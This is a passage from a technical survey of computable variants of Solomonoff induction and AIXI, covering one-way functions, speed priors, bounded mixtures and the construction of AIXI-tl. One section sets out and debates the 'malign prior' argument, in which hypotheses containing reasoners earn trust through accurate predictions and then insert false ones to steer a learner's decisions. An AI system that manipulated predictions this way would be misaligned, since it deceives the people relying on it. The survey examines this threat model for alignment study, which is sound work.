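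An agent that can choose its own experiments faces the same problem. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) considers pseudorandom functions, which use a secret seed to assign an answer to every possible question. A feasible observer cannot distinguish the answers from coin tosses, even if it asks as many questions as it has time for, in any order. If an environment rewards correct predictions of the answers to new questions, a feasible agent does no better than guessing, however it explores.

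### If one-way functions do not exist

All this depends on one-way functions existing. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a plausible example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Any one-way function is enough to build a secure generator. If the function merely rearranges the strings of a given length, a fairly simple construction applies it to the seed repeatedly and outputs one hard-to-guess bit each time.

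Impagliazzo and Levin consider the opposite case, in which one-way functions do not exist. A computer can then efficiently extrapolate most data that an efficient process generates. They use Mᵀ(x), a version of the Solomonoff prior that counts only what the universal machine prints within T steps.

Prediction is connected to inverting functions because we can treat the universal machine as a function from coin flips to output. Given the data x, a learner can choose at random among all inputs that make the machine print x, run the machine a little longer, and use the next bit as its prediction. In the earlier example with four programs, a random choice after the data 1101 selects C two times out of three and D otherwise, so this method predicts a 1 with probability 2/3, the same probability that Solomonoff's learner assigns.

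Inverting a function normally means finding any input that produces a given output, but this method needs a random one. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if there are no one-way functions, then for most outputs of any efficiently computable function, one can efficiently sample almost uniformly from the inputs that produce that output.

To estimate Mᵀ(x) itself, Impagliazzo and Levin use random lists of inputs. If one input in a thousand makes the machine print x, a random list of a few thousand inputs will probably contain one that does, while a list of ten probably will not. The length of the shortest list that contains such an input therefore indicates the size of Mᵀ(x), and finding the input is another inversion problem. They state that in a world without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can estimate Mᵀ(x) to within any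 chosen percentage, with high probability over the data. The algorithm doesn't need to know which process generated the data, provided the process takes at most T steps. They also state the converse, that this universal extrapolation is impossible if cryptography is possible.

A function could be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others, so *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states this equivalence for extrapolation that works at infinitely many lengths. A limit on memory has very different consequences from a limit on time. Impagliazzo and Levin note that a computer can calculate a version of the prior limited to S units of memory using only a constant multiple of S, whether or not one-way functions exist. But the calculation may take 2ˢ steps.

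### From typical environments to all environments

Impagliazzo and Levin left the details of their proof to a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) say in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that the ideas were not well understood as a result. Interest revived when Liu and Pass (2020) showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to calculate for a noticeable fraction of random strings. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps.

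*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives a full proof for inductive inference. Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which many search problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, so the hard problems cannot be used for cryptography. The paper's learner works in such a world under the assumption that a short random process generates the environment program, which then generates the data. It predicts well for most environments produced this way, but it may be far too slow for some.

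In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima removed this restriction by making a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A single polynomial-time algorithm can then learn the output of *every* efficient random process. If the process has a description of s bits, the learner's predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones for all but a fraction δ of the predictions. One version of the algorithm, which must be given the total number of predictions in advance, needs a constant multiple of s/(ε²δ) predictions. They also show that even a learner with unlimited time needs at least a constant multiple of s/ε² + s/δ. For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the first expression is 1,000,000 and the second is 110,000, before multiplying by the constants.

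Their assumption would make secure generators impossible, because an algorithm that approximated the length of a string's shortest fast description would immediately distinguish a generator's output from coin tosses. A million bits from the generator above have a fast description of 2,128 bits, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits.

The assumption is true if NP problems, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, are easy to solve on average. Most cryptographers believe that some are hard on average, so these theorems probably do not describe algorithms that anyone will run. But they show that pseudorandomness and closely related kinds of hardness are the only obstacle to this kind of efficient learning.

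### Prediction and compression without assumptions

Hirahara and Nanashima also characterise the data that an efficient predictor can learn, without assuming anything about one-way functions. They divide the data into short blocks and compress each block with a fast program that may read all the earlier blocks. For any family of data sources, an efficient predictor can predict the next bit with a small constant error exactly when the total length of these codes is close to the entropy, the average number of bits that an unlimited observer would need to encode the data.

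The million bits from the random seed fail this test if the generator is secure. Their entropy is only 128 bits, because the seed is the only source of uncertainty. But the shortest fast description of a 10-bit block is usually the block itself, since a program that reproduced it from the seed would need at least 128 bits. Describing the blocks separately therefore takes about a million bits in total, although a single fast program of 2,128 bits prints all of them.

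Suppose the blocks are 10 bits long and the predictor in their proof has seen 7,004 bits. It gives the first 7,000 to a universal machine as extra input, then runs the machine on random programs until one prints the last four bits. The next bit that this program prints is the prediction. Four random bits match the data about one time in sixteen, so the search takes a modest number of attempts.

Varying the time limit and block length in this method gives a fixed list of polynomial-time algorithms. If any efficient predictor can learn a data source to a given constant accuracy, some algorithm on the list can too. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because no single polynomial time limit is enough for all sources. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that large hidden constants may make the algorithms too slow to use.

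Compressing two strings as a whole can also differ from compressing them in order. With unlimited time, describing both together takes about as many bits as describing one and then using it to describe the other. This rule can fail under a time limit. If f is one-way and x is a random string of 1,000 bits, then x and f(x) together take about 1,000 bits, because one can calculate f(x) from x. Describing f(x) first and then x may take almost 2,000, because f(x) may help little in finding x quickly. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when the rule fails on average for a version of time-bounded complexity that allows random choices.

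### How much a bounded observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues use a similar idea to measure how much of a data source is learnable structure and how much is noise. They consider all probabilistic models that can both generate data and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. For each model P, they add its length in bits to the average number of bits it needs to encode the data X:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

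The model with the smallest total is the best explanation available to that observer. The length of this model is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term of the total is the time-bounded entropy.

Suppose a source produces a million bits. Each odd-numbered bit comes from the secure generator, whose seed is random and unknown, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

| Model | Length of model | Bits to encode the data | Total | Feasible? |
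|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bits are coin tosses | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | Yes |
| Odd bits are coin tosses, even bits repeat them | 100 | 500,000 | 500,100 | Yes |
| Odd bits come from the generator, even bits repeat them | 2,100 | 128 | 2,228 | No |

If no feasible model does better than these, the epiplexity is 100 bits and the entropy is 500,000 bits for an observer with polynomial time. For an observer with unlimited time, the epiplexity is 2,100 bits and the entropy is 128 bits. The polynomial-time observer learns the repetition and treats everything else as noise. It cannot use the generator, because calculating the probability of the data would require a search through the seeds.

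Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Entropy without a time limit does not distinguish this output from that of any other source with a 128-bit seed, and the output's Kolmogorov complexity is low.

A time limit can also give the observer more to learn. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, which determine how black and white cells on a grid change at each step, fit into a very short program. An observer with no time limit can predict the grid by running that program. An observer without enough time to run it can still predict a good deal by learning the patterns that appear, such as small shapes that move across the grid. A model of these patterns may be much longer than the rules.

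The mathematical evidence that much of this structure exists is weak so far. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources of n-bit strings grows at least in proportion to log n. For strings of a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. They consider this far too little to account for natural data, whose epiplexity they estimate by training neural networks. One estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 to 2 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. These estimates depend on the network and its training, so they do not establish how much every possible fast program could learn.

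### What depends on one-way functions

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The evidence that they do exist is that many people have tried and failed to invert the best candidates.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which takes only slightly more time than the predictor | None |
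| A predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n has a complexity of about n | None |
| Efficient next-bit prediction is equivalent to efficient compression block by block | None |
| Some quickly generated sequences are unpredictable for every polynomial-time learner | One-way functions exist |
| Some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n | One-way functions exist |
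| A polynomial-time learner can extrapolate typical data from efficient processes | One-way functions do not exist |
| One polynomial-time learner works for every efficient process | Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to approximate |

Even if every cryptographic system turned out to be breakable, a predictor with a time limit would still fail on environments that take slightly longer than that limit to compute. But learning the environments within the limit might take far fewer steps. Running all programs of length l for t steps each takes about t · 2ˡ steps, whereas under the assumption in the last row of the table, the number of steps Hirahara and Nanashima's learner needs is only a fixed power of t.

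## Agents that consider only short and fast environment programs

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and shorten its list of hypotheses. Hutter tries this in 2003 before he introduces AIXI-tl. His bounded mixture is the universal mixture cut down to environments with a description of at most l bits and a computing time of at most t steps:

ξₜₗ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ),

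summed over all ρ that meet both limits. Silent programs no longer cause trouble, because the agent discards any program that has not answered after t steps.

Environments within the limits keep their weights, so dominance still holds for this smaller class, with the same bounds on total surprise. Hutter expects many tasks to fit within reasonable limits, such as classifying examples or finding the minimum of a function. He is less confident about games, where the environment contains an opponent whose behavior may be hard to compute, and about physical systems such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

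### The cost of the bounded mixture

Suppose there are E possible percepts per cycle. To find the probability of a history of k cycles, the agent runs about 2ˡ short programs for up to t steps each. Not every program defines a proper probability assignment, so the agent has to convert each one into such an assignment by evaluating it for every possible percept in every cycle so far. The total computation time is therefore proportional to E · k · 2ˡ · t.

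The agent must also plan. If it looks h cycles ahead, there are (A · E)ʰ possible continuations of the history. Hutter states that an optimised algorithm can choose an action in a time proportional to

(A · E)ʰ · 2ˡ · t.

The table gives this product for two actions, four percepts and t = 1,000, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Program length l | Cycles ahead h | Steps per action | Time per action |
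|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 20 bits | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 38 years |
| 40 bits | 20 | 1.3 × 10³³ | 40 million years |

Adding twenty bits to the program length multiplies the computation by about a million, and planning ten more cycles ahead multiplies it by about a billion. An agent that already knew its environment would avoid the factor 2ˡ but would still have to search the planning tree.

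### A different agent from AIXI-tl

People often confuse the bounded-mixture agent with AIXI-tl. The LessWrong wiki describes AIXI-tl as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t", but this describes the bounded-mixture agent. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) reads Hutter the same way, and says that AIXI-tl limits the length of the programs that model the environment and stops each of them after a timeout.

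In Hutter's construction, l and t limit the policy programs, which choose actions. The agent selects among these programs using proofs and judges them by their expected reward under the full universal mixture. If l is 100 and the true environment has no description shorter than 1,000 bits, the bounded mixture gives that environment no weight. AIXI-tl might still do well there if some 100-bit policy does well and can justify its choices. Katayama's claim to have found agents more powerful than AIXI-tl is therefore a claim about the bounded-mixture agent.

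### A fixed time limit and a growing history

The history gets longer with every cycle, but the time limit t stays the same. If a program starts afresh in each cycle, it can read at most t symbols of the history. With a limit of a million steps and percepts of 1,000 bits, it can read the percepts of at most 1,000 cycles, so it cannot model an environment that responds to everything that happened in the last 2,000 cycles.

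Such a program also fails on some very simple data. Suppose it reads the last three bits of a sequence and always predicts a definite next bit. There are only eight combinations of three bits, so one of them must soon recur, and from then on a sequence that follows the program's rule repeats itself. The Thue-Morse sequence never settles into repetition. It starts with 0 and grows by a single rule: go through the sequence from the beginning, and for each 0 write 01, for each 1 write 10. This gives

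0110100110010110…

The bits 001 occur twice in this stretch, followed the first time by 1 and the second time by 0. A three-bit window is therefore too short, and so is any fixed window.

An incremental program, which keeps its working memory from one cycle to the next, can generate this sequence easily because it stores its place in the earlier output and needs only a few steps for each new bit. But a fixed t limits incremental programs too, because they can generate only sequences computable in real time, meaning that the number of steps between consecutive symbols has a fixed upper bound.

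In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns asked which numbers have digits of this kind. The Hartmanis–Stearns conjecture, which is still unproven, is that no irrational algebraic number does. An algebraic number is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as √2, which solves x² = 2. If the conjecture is true, no program with a fixed time limit per digit can print the digits of √2 forever, although a short program can print them if its time per digit is allowed to keep growing.

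This matters more in theory than in practice, since later digits of √2 need not take much longer to compute than earlier ones. If a program needed 20 · log₂ n steps to compute the nth digit, a limit of 1,000 steps per digit would be enough for the first 2⁵⁰ digits, or about 10¹⁵. The restriction to programs that start afresh is much more serious, because it can matter after a few thousand cycles.

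### Learning when no hypothesis is true

When the limits exclude the true environment, the learner can use only false hypotheses. Suppose it receives the Thue-Morse sequence, but its only hypotheses are coins that come up 1 with probability ¼, ½ and ¾, each with a prior of one third. The sequence consists of the pairs 01 and 10. The fair coin gives each pair a probability of ¼, and both biased coins give it 3/16, so each pair multiplies the ratio of a biased coin's weight to the fair coin's by ¾.

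| Bits seen | Posterior of the fair coin | Total surprise of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.68 | 10 bits |
| 20 | 0.90 | 20 bits |
| 100 | 0.999999 | 100 bits |

The learner becomes almost certain that the sequence comes from the fair coin, and it loses one bit per symbol forever. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's learner would lose at most 100 bits in total. Dominance still holds for the three coins, so the learner never does much worse than the best of them, but even the best coin doesn't capture the pattern.

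This ignorance can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose that in every cycle the agent may either guess the next bit, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline to guess and receive 0.6. An agent that believes the bits are fair coin flips expects 0.5 from guessing, so it always declines. After a thousand cycles it has collected 600 instead of the 1,000 it would have received by guessing every bit correctly. It sees every bit even though it never guesses, and each one strengthens its belief that guessing is not worthwhile.

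In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk studied Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is false. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior typically concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If two hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle on either. For example, a learner might consider only biases of ¼ and ¾ for a coin that is actually fair. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in favour of one false hypothesis. The lead will switch between heads and tails infinitely often, so the learner will later be just as certain of the other hypothesis.

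When the learner is nearly certain of either coin, it loses about 1.21 bits per toss, while predicting with the fair coin would lose 1 bit. It could do better by averaging the two coins' predictions equally at every toss, since the average of ¼ and ¾ is ½. Bayes' rule does not do this, because it shifts weight towards whichever coin has fitted the past tosses better.

Infra-Bayesianism, an approach associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she agrees with an example about a sequence whose odd-numbered bits are hard to predict. A Bayesian might treat these bits as fair coin tosses. If one third of them are ones, that hypothesis is false, but a set that allows many frequencies can still contain the truth. If it does, a learner with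 that set can study the even-numbered bits without committing to a false model of the odd ones.

### Hutter's chess objection

Hutter thinks the bounded mixture is practically useless for acting, even when the true environment is in the class. He compares it with an agent that knows the environment and plans by brute force. The bounded agent takes 2ˡ times as long and chooses at least as well, measured by expected reward. In chess, it would therefore be better than any player that examines all continuations within a time t, if it had 2ˡ times as long. But brute force is a poor way to play chess, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves, which gives 1.8 billion ways to play just the next three moves for each player.

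Good chess programs do better because they discard poor lines early and evaluate positions by their features. The bounded mixture cannot include these methods, because its programs describe environments, not ways of playing. The agent would therefore never consider using a program that plays excellent chess, even if a short, fast one existed.

The objection is weaker for prediction. A predictor of binary sequences looks only one step ahead, so the planning tree nearly disappears. The bounded mixture then competes with all prediction programs of length l that take at most t/2 steps and start afresh for each prediction. But Hutter adds that probably every practically interesting AI system reuses its earlier calculations, which is one reason he turned from limiting environment programs to limiting policy programs.

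### Discounting slow programs

A program that takes 1,000 steps has its full weight in a bounded mixture with t = 1,000, while one that takes 1,001 has none. A speed prior has no such threshold and gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a second version of their own. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, the two are

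S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the first formula holds up to a constant factor and both sums run over all programs that print x. In both, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. An extra bit of length also halves its weight in S_Kt, but divides it by four in S_Fast.

This difference can change which of two programs gets more weight. Suppose program A is 10 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps, while program B is 20 bits long and takes 2⁵. The Solomonoff prior gives A 1,024 times the weight of B. S_Kt gives them weights of 2⁻³⁰ and 2⁻²⁵, so B gets 32 times the weight of A. S_Fast gives them 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁵, so A gets 32 times the weight of B.

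The discount adds few mistakes when a fast program generates the data. Suppose a 100-bit program needs n² steps to print n bits. After a million bits it has taken 10¹² steps, which reduces its weight by about 40 bits. A learner that uses S_Kt therefore makes at most about 140 mistakes, compared with at most 100 for Solomonoff's learner. With S_Fast, the limit is about 240. In general, a learner that uses either speed prior makes a number of mistakes that grows at most in proportion to log n on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

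For random data, Filan and colleagues have a guarantee only for S_Kt. If an efficient program can calculate the true probabilities to within a constant factor, the excess loss of S_Kt is at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where L is the loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution and D grows at most in proportion to log n. For S_Fast, the same method gives nothing useful. A typical string of n coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits, and S_Fast counts that length twice, so the limit on its excess loss grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast really does lack a good bound for random data.

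S_Fast is easier to compute, though. It is defined by an algorithm that works in phases, and phase i runs each program of length ℓ for up to 2^(i−ℓ) steps. After k phases, the contributions to S_Fast not yet counted total at most 2⁻ᵏ. If a string has a value of 2⁻²⁰, 27 phases and about 7 billion steps are enough to compute it to within 1 per cent. For S_Kt, the uncounted part may shrink only like 2/(k + 1), because very long programs can together have substantial weight. Computing S_Kt to the same accuracy could require 210 million phases, and phase 100 alone takes about 10³² steps.

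| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute for any data, at most | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute when a polynomial-time program generates the data, at most | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Computable in polynomial time for all data | No | No |
| Mistakes on sequences printed in polynomial time | At most proportional to log n | At most proportional to log n |
| Useful bound for random data | None proved | Yes |

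The last entry in the second row for S_Fast is compatible with the existence of secure pseudorandom generators, whose output no polynomial-time learner can predict. "Polynomial" in that entry describes how the predictor's time grows when the program p that generates the data is fixed, and it allows a constant factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)). This factor is about 10¹² for a 20-bit program and 2⁴²⁵⁶ for the 2,128-bit program that consists of a generator and its seed.

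Filan and colleagues contrast speed priors with a predictor that Vladimir Vovk described in 1989. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but its designer must choose a time limit for the hypotheses in advance, and it can fail on data that take longer to compute. S_Kt requires no such choice and covers every polynomial limit at once, but it takes far longer to compute. No polynomial-time predictor could cover every polynomial limit, by the diagonal argument.

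### Programs that always finish

Katayama's agent UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI) removes the limits on both the length and the running time of environment programs. It considers only programs written in a language in which every program always finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such languages restrict repetition. For example, a program may call itself only on a smaller part of its input.

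There are still infinitely many programs, but the agent can calculate the total weight of those it has not run. Suppose it has run programs that carry 99 per cent of the weight, and they contribute 0.60 to the value of action L and 0.55 to that of R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent looks one cycle ahead, the other programs can add at most 0.01 to either value. R is therefore worth at most 0.56, so L is better. AIXI can't set such a limit, because it can't determine whether a program that is still running will ever contribute anything.

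Exact ties between actions would keep the agent calculating forever. Katayama avoids them by subtracting a tiny random amount, such as a random fraction of 2⁻⁶⁴, from each program's weight. He proves that UCAI then finds the best action in finite time with probability 1. But if only these random amounts separate two actions, the agent may have to run programs up to about 64 bits long, and there could be as many as 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

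Katayama argues that the language excludes little of importance, because the world does not have to finish an endless calculation within one cycle. An environment can still contain a computer that works on a problem over many cycles. However, no such language can express every computable environment, and a program guaranteed to finish may still take longer than the age of the universe.

He suggests that at a deadline UCAI could act on the digits it has calculated so far. He thinks it would still be more powerful than an agent with a fixed timeout, because it can ignore long programs once short ones have determined the choice. This seems doubtful if a short program is very slow. Because such a program has a large weight, UCAI may be unable to determine even the first digit without waiting for it, whereas the bounded-mixture agent would discard it after t steps.

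### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Solomonoff's prior takes no account of running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe from a simple beginning. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2016 that hypotheses of this kind might manipulate the learner's predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument:

1. A short program specifies the laws and starting state of a simple universe, where intelligent beings with their own goals eventually evolve.
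2. The program also has an output rule that turns some part of that universe into predictions, for instance by reading one location at regular intervals.
3. The beings discover that their universe has simple laws and conclude that people elsewhere may use it as a hypothesis. They take control of the locations that a simple output rule would read, and write accurate predictions there.
4. These predictions give the program a high posterior weight. When an important decision depends on it, the beings write a false prediction that serves their goals.

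Xu estimates that such a program might take only 16 bytes, or 128 bits, if the universe is Conway's Game of Life. This includes 8 bytes for the starting pattern and 2 for the output rule. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

A program that describes our world directly avoids this cost, but it must pick out one camera or data file from everything else in the world, while the beings can concentrate on data that affect important decisions. Xu's rough figures put this advantage at a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits, which would not make up for 128 bits. He also argues that the data behind a real decision contain at least a million bytes, so a few more bytes for a simulated universe hardly matter. But the direct program must account for the same data, and only the difference in length between the two programs affects their relative weight. These estimates are too rough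 to settle which program is shorter.

Michael Cohen objects in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that the beings cannot find out what the output rule reads, because nothing in their universe depends on it. He considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write 0, write 1 or do nothing. There are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, so guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. He also doubts that sensible beings would use resources on such a guess.

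Christiano replies that a rule for reading a particular camera is also very complicated, and that the beings can control many likely outputs at once, such as by arranging giant clumps of matter or building vast numbers of cameras. They could also save resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, which reduces the program's weight by about 7 bits. He is right that the beings' program has to compete only with others that predict the camera equally well, but nobody has counted the bits in that program or its competitors.

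A limit on running time changes the comparison. Suppose the beings' program is 200 bits long and takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while the direct program is 250 bits long and takes 2²⁰.

| Prior | Weight of the beings' program | Weight of the direct program |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁰ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁷⁰ |
| S_Fast | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁵²⁰ |
| Bounded mixture, l = 300 and t = 2³⁰ | 0 | 2⁻²⁵⁰ |

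The bounded mixture excludes the beings' program, and S_Kt gives it 30 bits less weight than the direct program. S_Fast still gives the beings' program more weight, because it counts the direct program's extra length twice.

A time limit also restricts what the beings can work out. The learner runs an enormous number of programs, while the beings have only the time the learner gives to one program. A participant in the online discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that the beings would have to understand the learner well enough to control it while using much less computation than it does. Another participant replies that this is quite possible, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

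Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than he used to, though he still has reservations. He points out that Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and he thinks this mistake might let the beings in Christiano's argument manipulate its predictions. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, believes a more general argument works without Solomonoff induction. If so, changing how the prior treats running time might not be enough to prevent the problem.

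A strict time limit can also exclude the true program. If the direct program in the table needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps to simulate the physics around the camera, the bounded mixture would give it no weight either. The learner would then have to rely on whichever false hypothesis fitted best, like the learner that modelled the Thue-Morse sequence as fair coin tosses.

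## How AIXI-tl is built

AIXI-tl applies its limits, l and t, to policy programs instead of environment programs, so it avoids the brute-force planning that the bounded mixture requires. It rates these policy programs by their expected reward under the full universal mixture ξ.

In each cycle AIXI-tl runs all these policy programs and follows the one with the highest estimated future reward. Hutter calls this a best vote, in contrast to the weighted majority of environment programs in the bounded mixture. A policy program may plan by any method that fits within the length and time limits. AIXI-tl itself doesn't search through possible futures, so its computing time no longer contains the factor (A · E)ʰ for looking h cycles ahead.

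Hutter's ideal is an agent that takes t steps per cycle and does at least as well as every other agent with the same limit. He suspects that no such agent exists, just as no computable measure dominates all the others, so he aims for one that takes c · t steps, where c is about 2ˡ. Running all short programs is an old idea, which he compares to waiting for one of many typing monkeys to produce Shakespeare. He adds a method for recognising the best program. He first described this method in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

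### Claimed values

The ideal measure of a policy program p is its expected future reward under ξ:

V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (reward that p receives from q up to the horizon),

summed over all environment programs q that agree with the history. Suppose the agent looks only one cycle ahead, and three environment programs still agree with the history. Two of them are quick to simulate, but q3 takes far more than t steps to answer.

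| Environment program | Length | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| q2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 10 |
| q3 (slow) | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 10 |

The value of A is 4/8 = 0.5, and the value of B is 10/32 + 10/4 = 2.8125, so AIXI takes B.

The weights add up to 13/32 instead of 1, so these values would have to be divided by 13/32 to give expected rewards, which are 1.23 and 6.92. Hutter leaves out this division because the divisor is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which one is best. Leaving it out also makes it possible to approach the optimal value from below. Someone who had simulated only q1 and q2 would divide by 5/32 and get 3.2 for A, which is much too high. Without the division, the result is 0.5, which is correct for A and too low for B.

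AIXI-tl cannot calculate V(p) itself, because that would require running infinitely many environment programs, some of which never return an output. Instead, each policy program has t steps in every cycle to output an action and a number w, its own estimate of V(p). AIXI-tl then takes the action of the program with the highest w.

A policy program must also be able to continue after actions it did not recommend. If AIXI-tl follows one program and takes action A, a program that recommended B must choose its next action from a history that contains A. Each program therefore receives the actions AIXI-tl took as well as the percepts. AIXI-tl can't drop the programs that recommended different actions earlier, because one of them may become the best in a later cycle.

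### Valid approximations

If programs could output any number they liked, one that always output 10¹⁰⁰ would win every vote. Hutter therefore admits only valid approximations, which are programs whose claimed value never exceeds their true value. He writes this condition as VA(p):

for every cycle k and every possible history before it, wₖ ≤ V(p after that history).

The condition covers all histories, including ones that will never occur. V(p) is the reward that p would receive if it also chose all the later actions up to the horizon, even though AIXI-tl may switch to another program in the next cycle. The condition allows claims that are too low, so if no reward is negative, a program that always claims 0 is a valid approximation, whatever actions it recommends.

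No general method can decide whether VA(p) is true. For any program r, we can build a program p that runs r for k steps in cycle k, then outputs a value estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ if r has halted and 0 otherwise. If every true value is below 10¹⁰⁰, p is a valid approximation exactly when r never halts, so deciding VA(p) would solve the halting problem. AIXI-tl therefore accepts a policy program p only if VA(p) has a proof of at most l_P bits in a fixed formal system. The bound l_P is a third limit, besides l and t.

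### Proving a lower bound

Although V(p) depends on infinitely many programs, we can prove a lower bound on it if no reward is negative, because each environment program then adds zero or a positive amount to the sum. A policy program can simulate as many environment programs as it has time for, ignore the rest and output the total as its claimed value. In the example, a program that simulates q1 and q2 can output 0.5 for A or 0.3125 for B. The claimed value for B is valid, even though it is far below the true value of 2.8125.

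This would fail if rewards could be negative. If q3 gave a reward of −10 for A, the true value of A would be 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. A claim of 0.5 would then be false, and simulating q1 and q2 would not reveal the error.

VA(p) is fairly easy to prove for programs of this kind, because one only has to show from the code that p adds up rewards found by simulating environment programs that agree with the history, and gives each the right weight. Hutter also allows for programs that try to prove each claim on their own work tape when they need it, and claim 0 if they fail. One can prove VA(p) for these programs from their code too.

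He uses this to show that claimed values can come arbitrarily close to the optimal value, which AIXI achieves. A procedure that never halts approaches the optimal value from below. Program pᵢ stops this procedure after i steps, then outputs the best action found so far and the current lower bound. As i grows, the claimed values converge to the optimal value. The programs differ only in i, so essentially the same proof covers all of them, and storing i takes only about 40 bits even for a trillion steps. The number of steps needed for a good bound can vary from cycle to cycle, but AIXI-tl can follow a different program in each cycle.

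When the horizon spans several cycles, a claim may depend on a plan for the later actions, so the program has to keep to that plan unless it finds another with at least as high a bound. Otherwise it could justify a claim with one plan and then carry out a worse one.

### The nine steps

The complete algorithm, as Hutter gives it, works as follows:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits and read it as a proof in the formal system. Whenever a string is a correct proof of VA(p) for some program p, keep p.
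2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If it doesn't produce an action and a claimed value within t steps in some cycle, stop it and record a claimed value of 0 with an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining program on the history. From the second cycle on, each program receives only the latest action and percept and continues its earlier computation.
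6. Select the program with the highest claimed value.
7. Perform the action that this program recommends.
8. Receive a percept from the environment.
9. Begin the next cycle at step 5.

AIXI-tl runs steps 1 to 4 only once, before it receives any data, so the list of admitted programs never changes, although their output does. Step 3 also keeps every program valid after a timeout, since a claim of 0 is never too high when no reward is negative.

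### Choosing between A and B

In the example, suppose the limits allow policy programs that simulate q1 and q2, but no admitted program contains any information about q3. The highest claimed value is 0.5 for A and 0.3125 for B, so AIXI-tl takes A.

| Situation | Highest claim for A | Highest claim for B | AIXI-tl's action | True value of A | True value of B | AIXI's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
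| q1 and q2 simulated, q3 ignored | 0.5 | 0.3125 | A | 0.5 | 2.8125 | B |
| A percept has refuted q1 | 0 | 0.3125 | B | 0 | 2.8125 | B |
| Setup has found a short proof about q3 | 0.5 | 2.8125 | B | 0.5 | 2.8125 | B |

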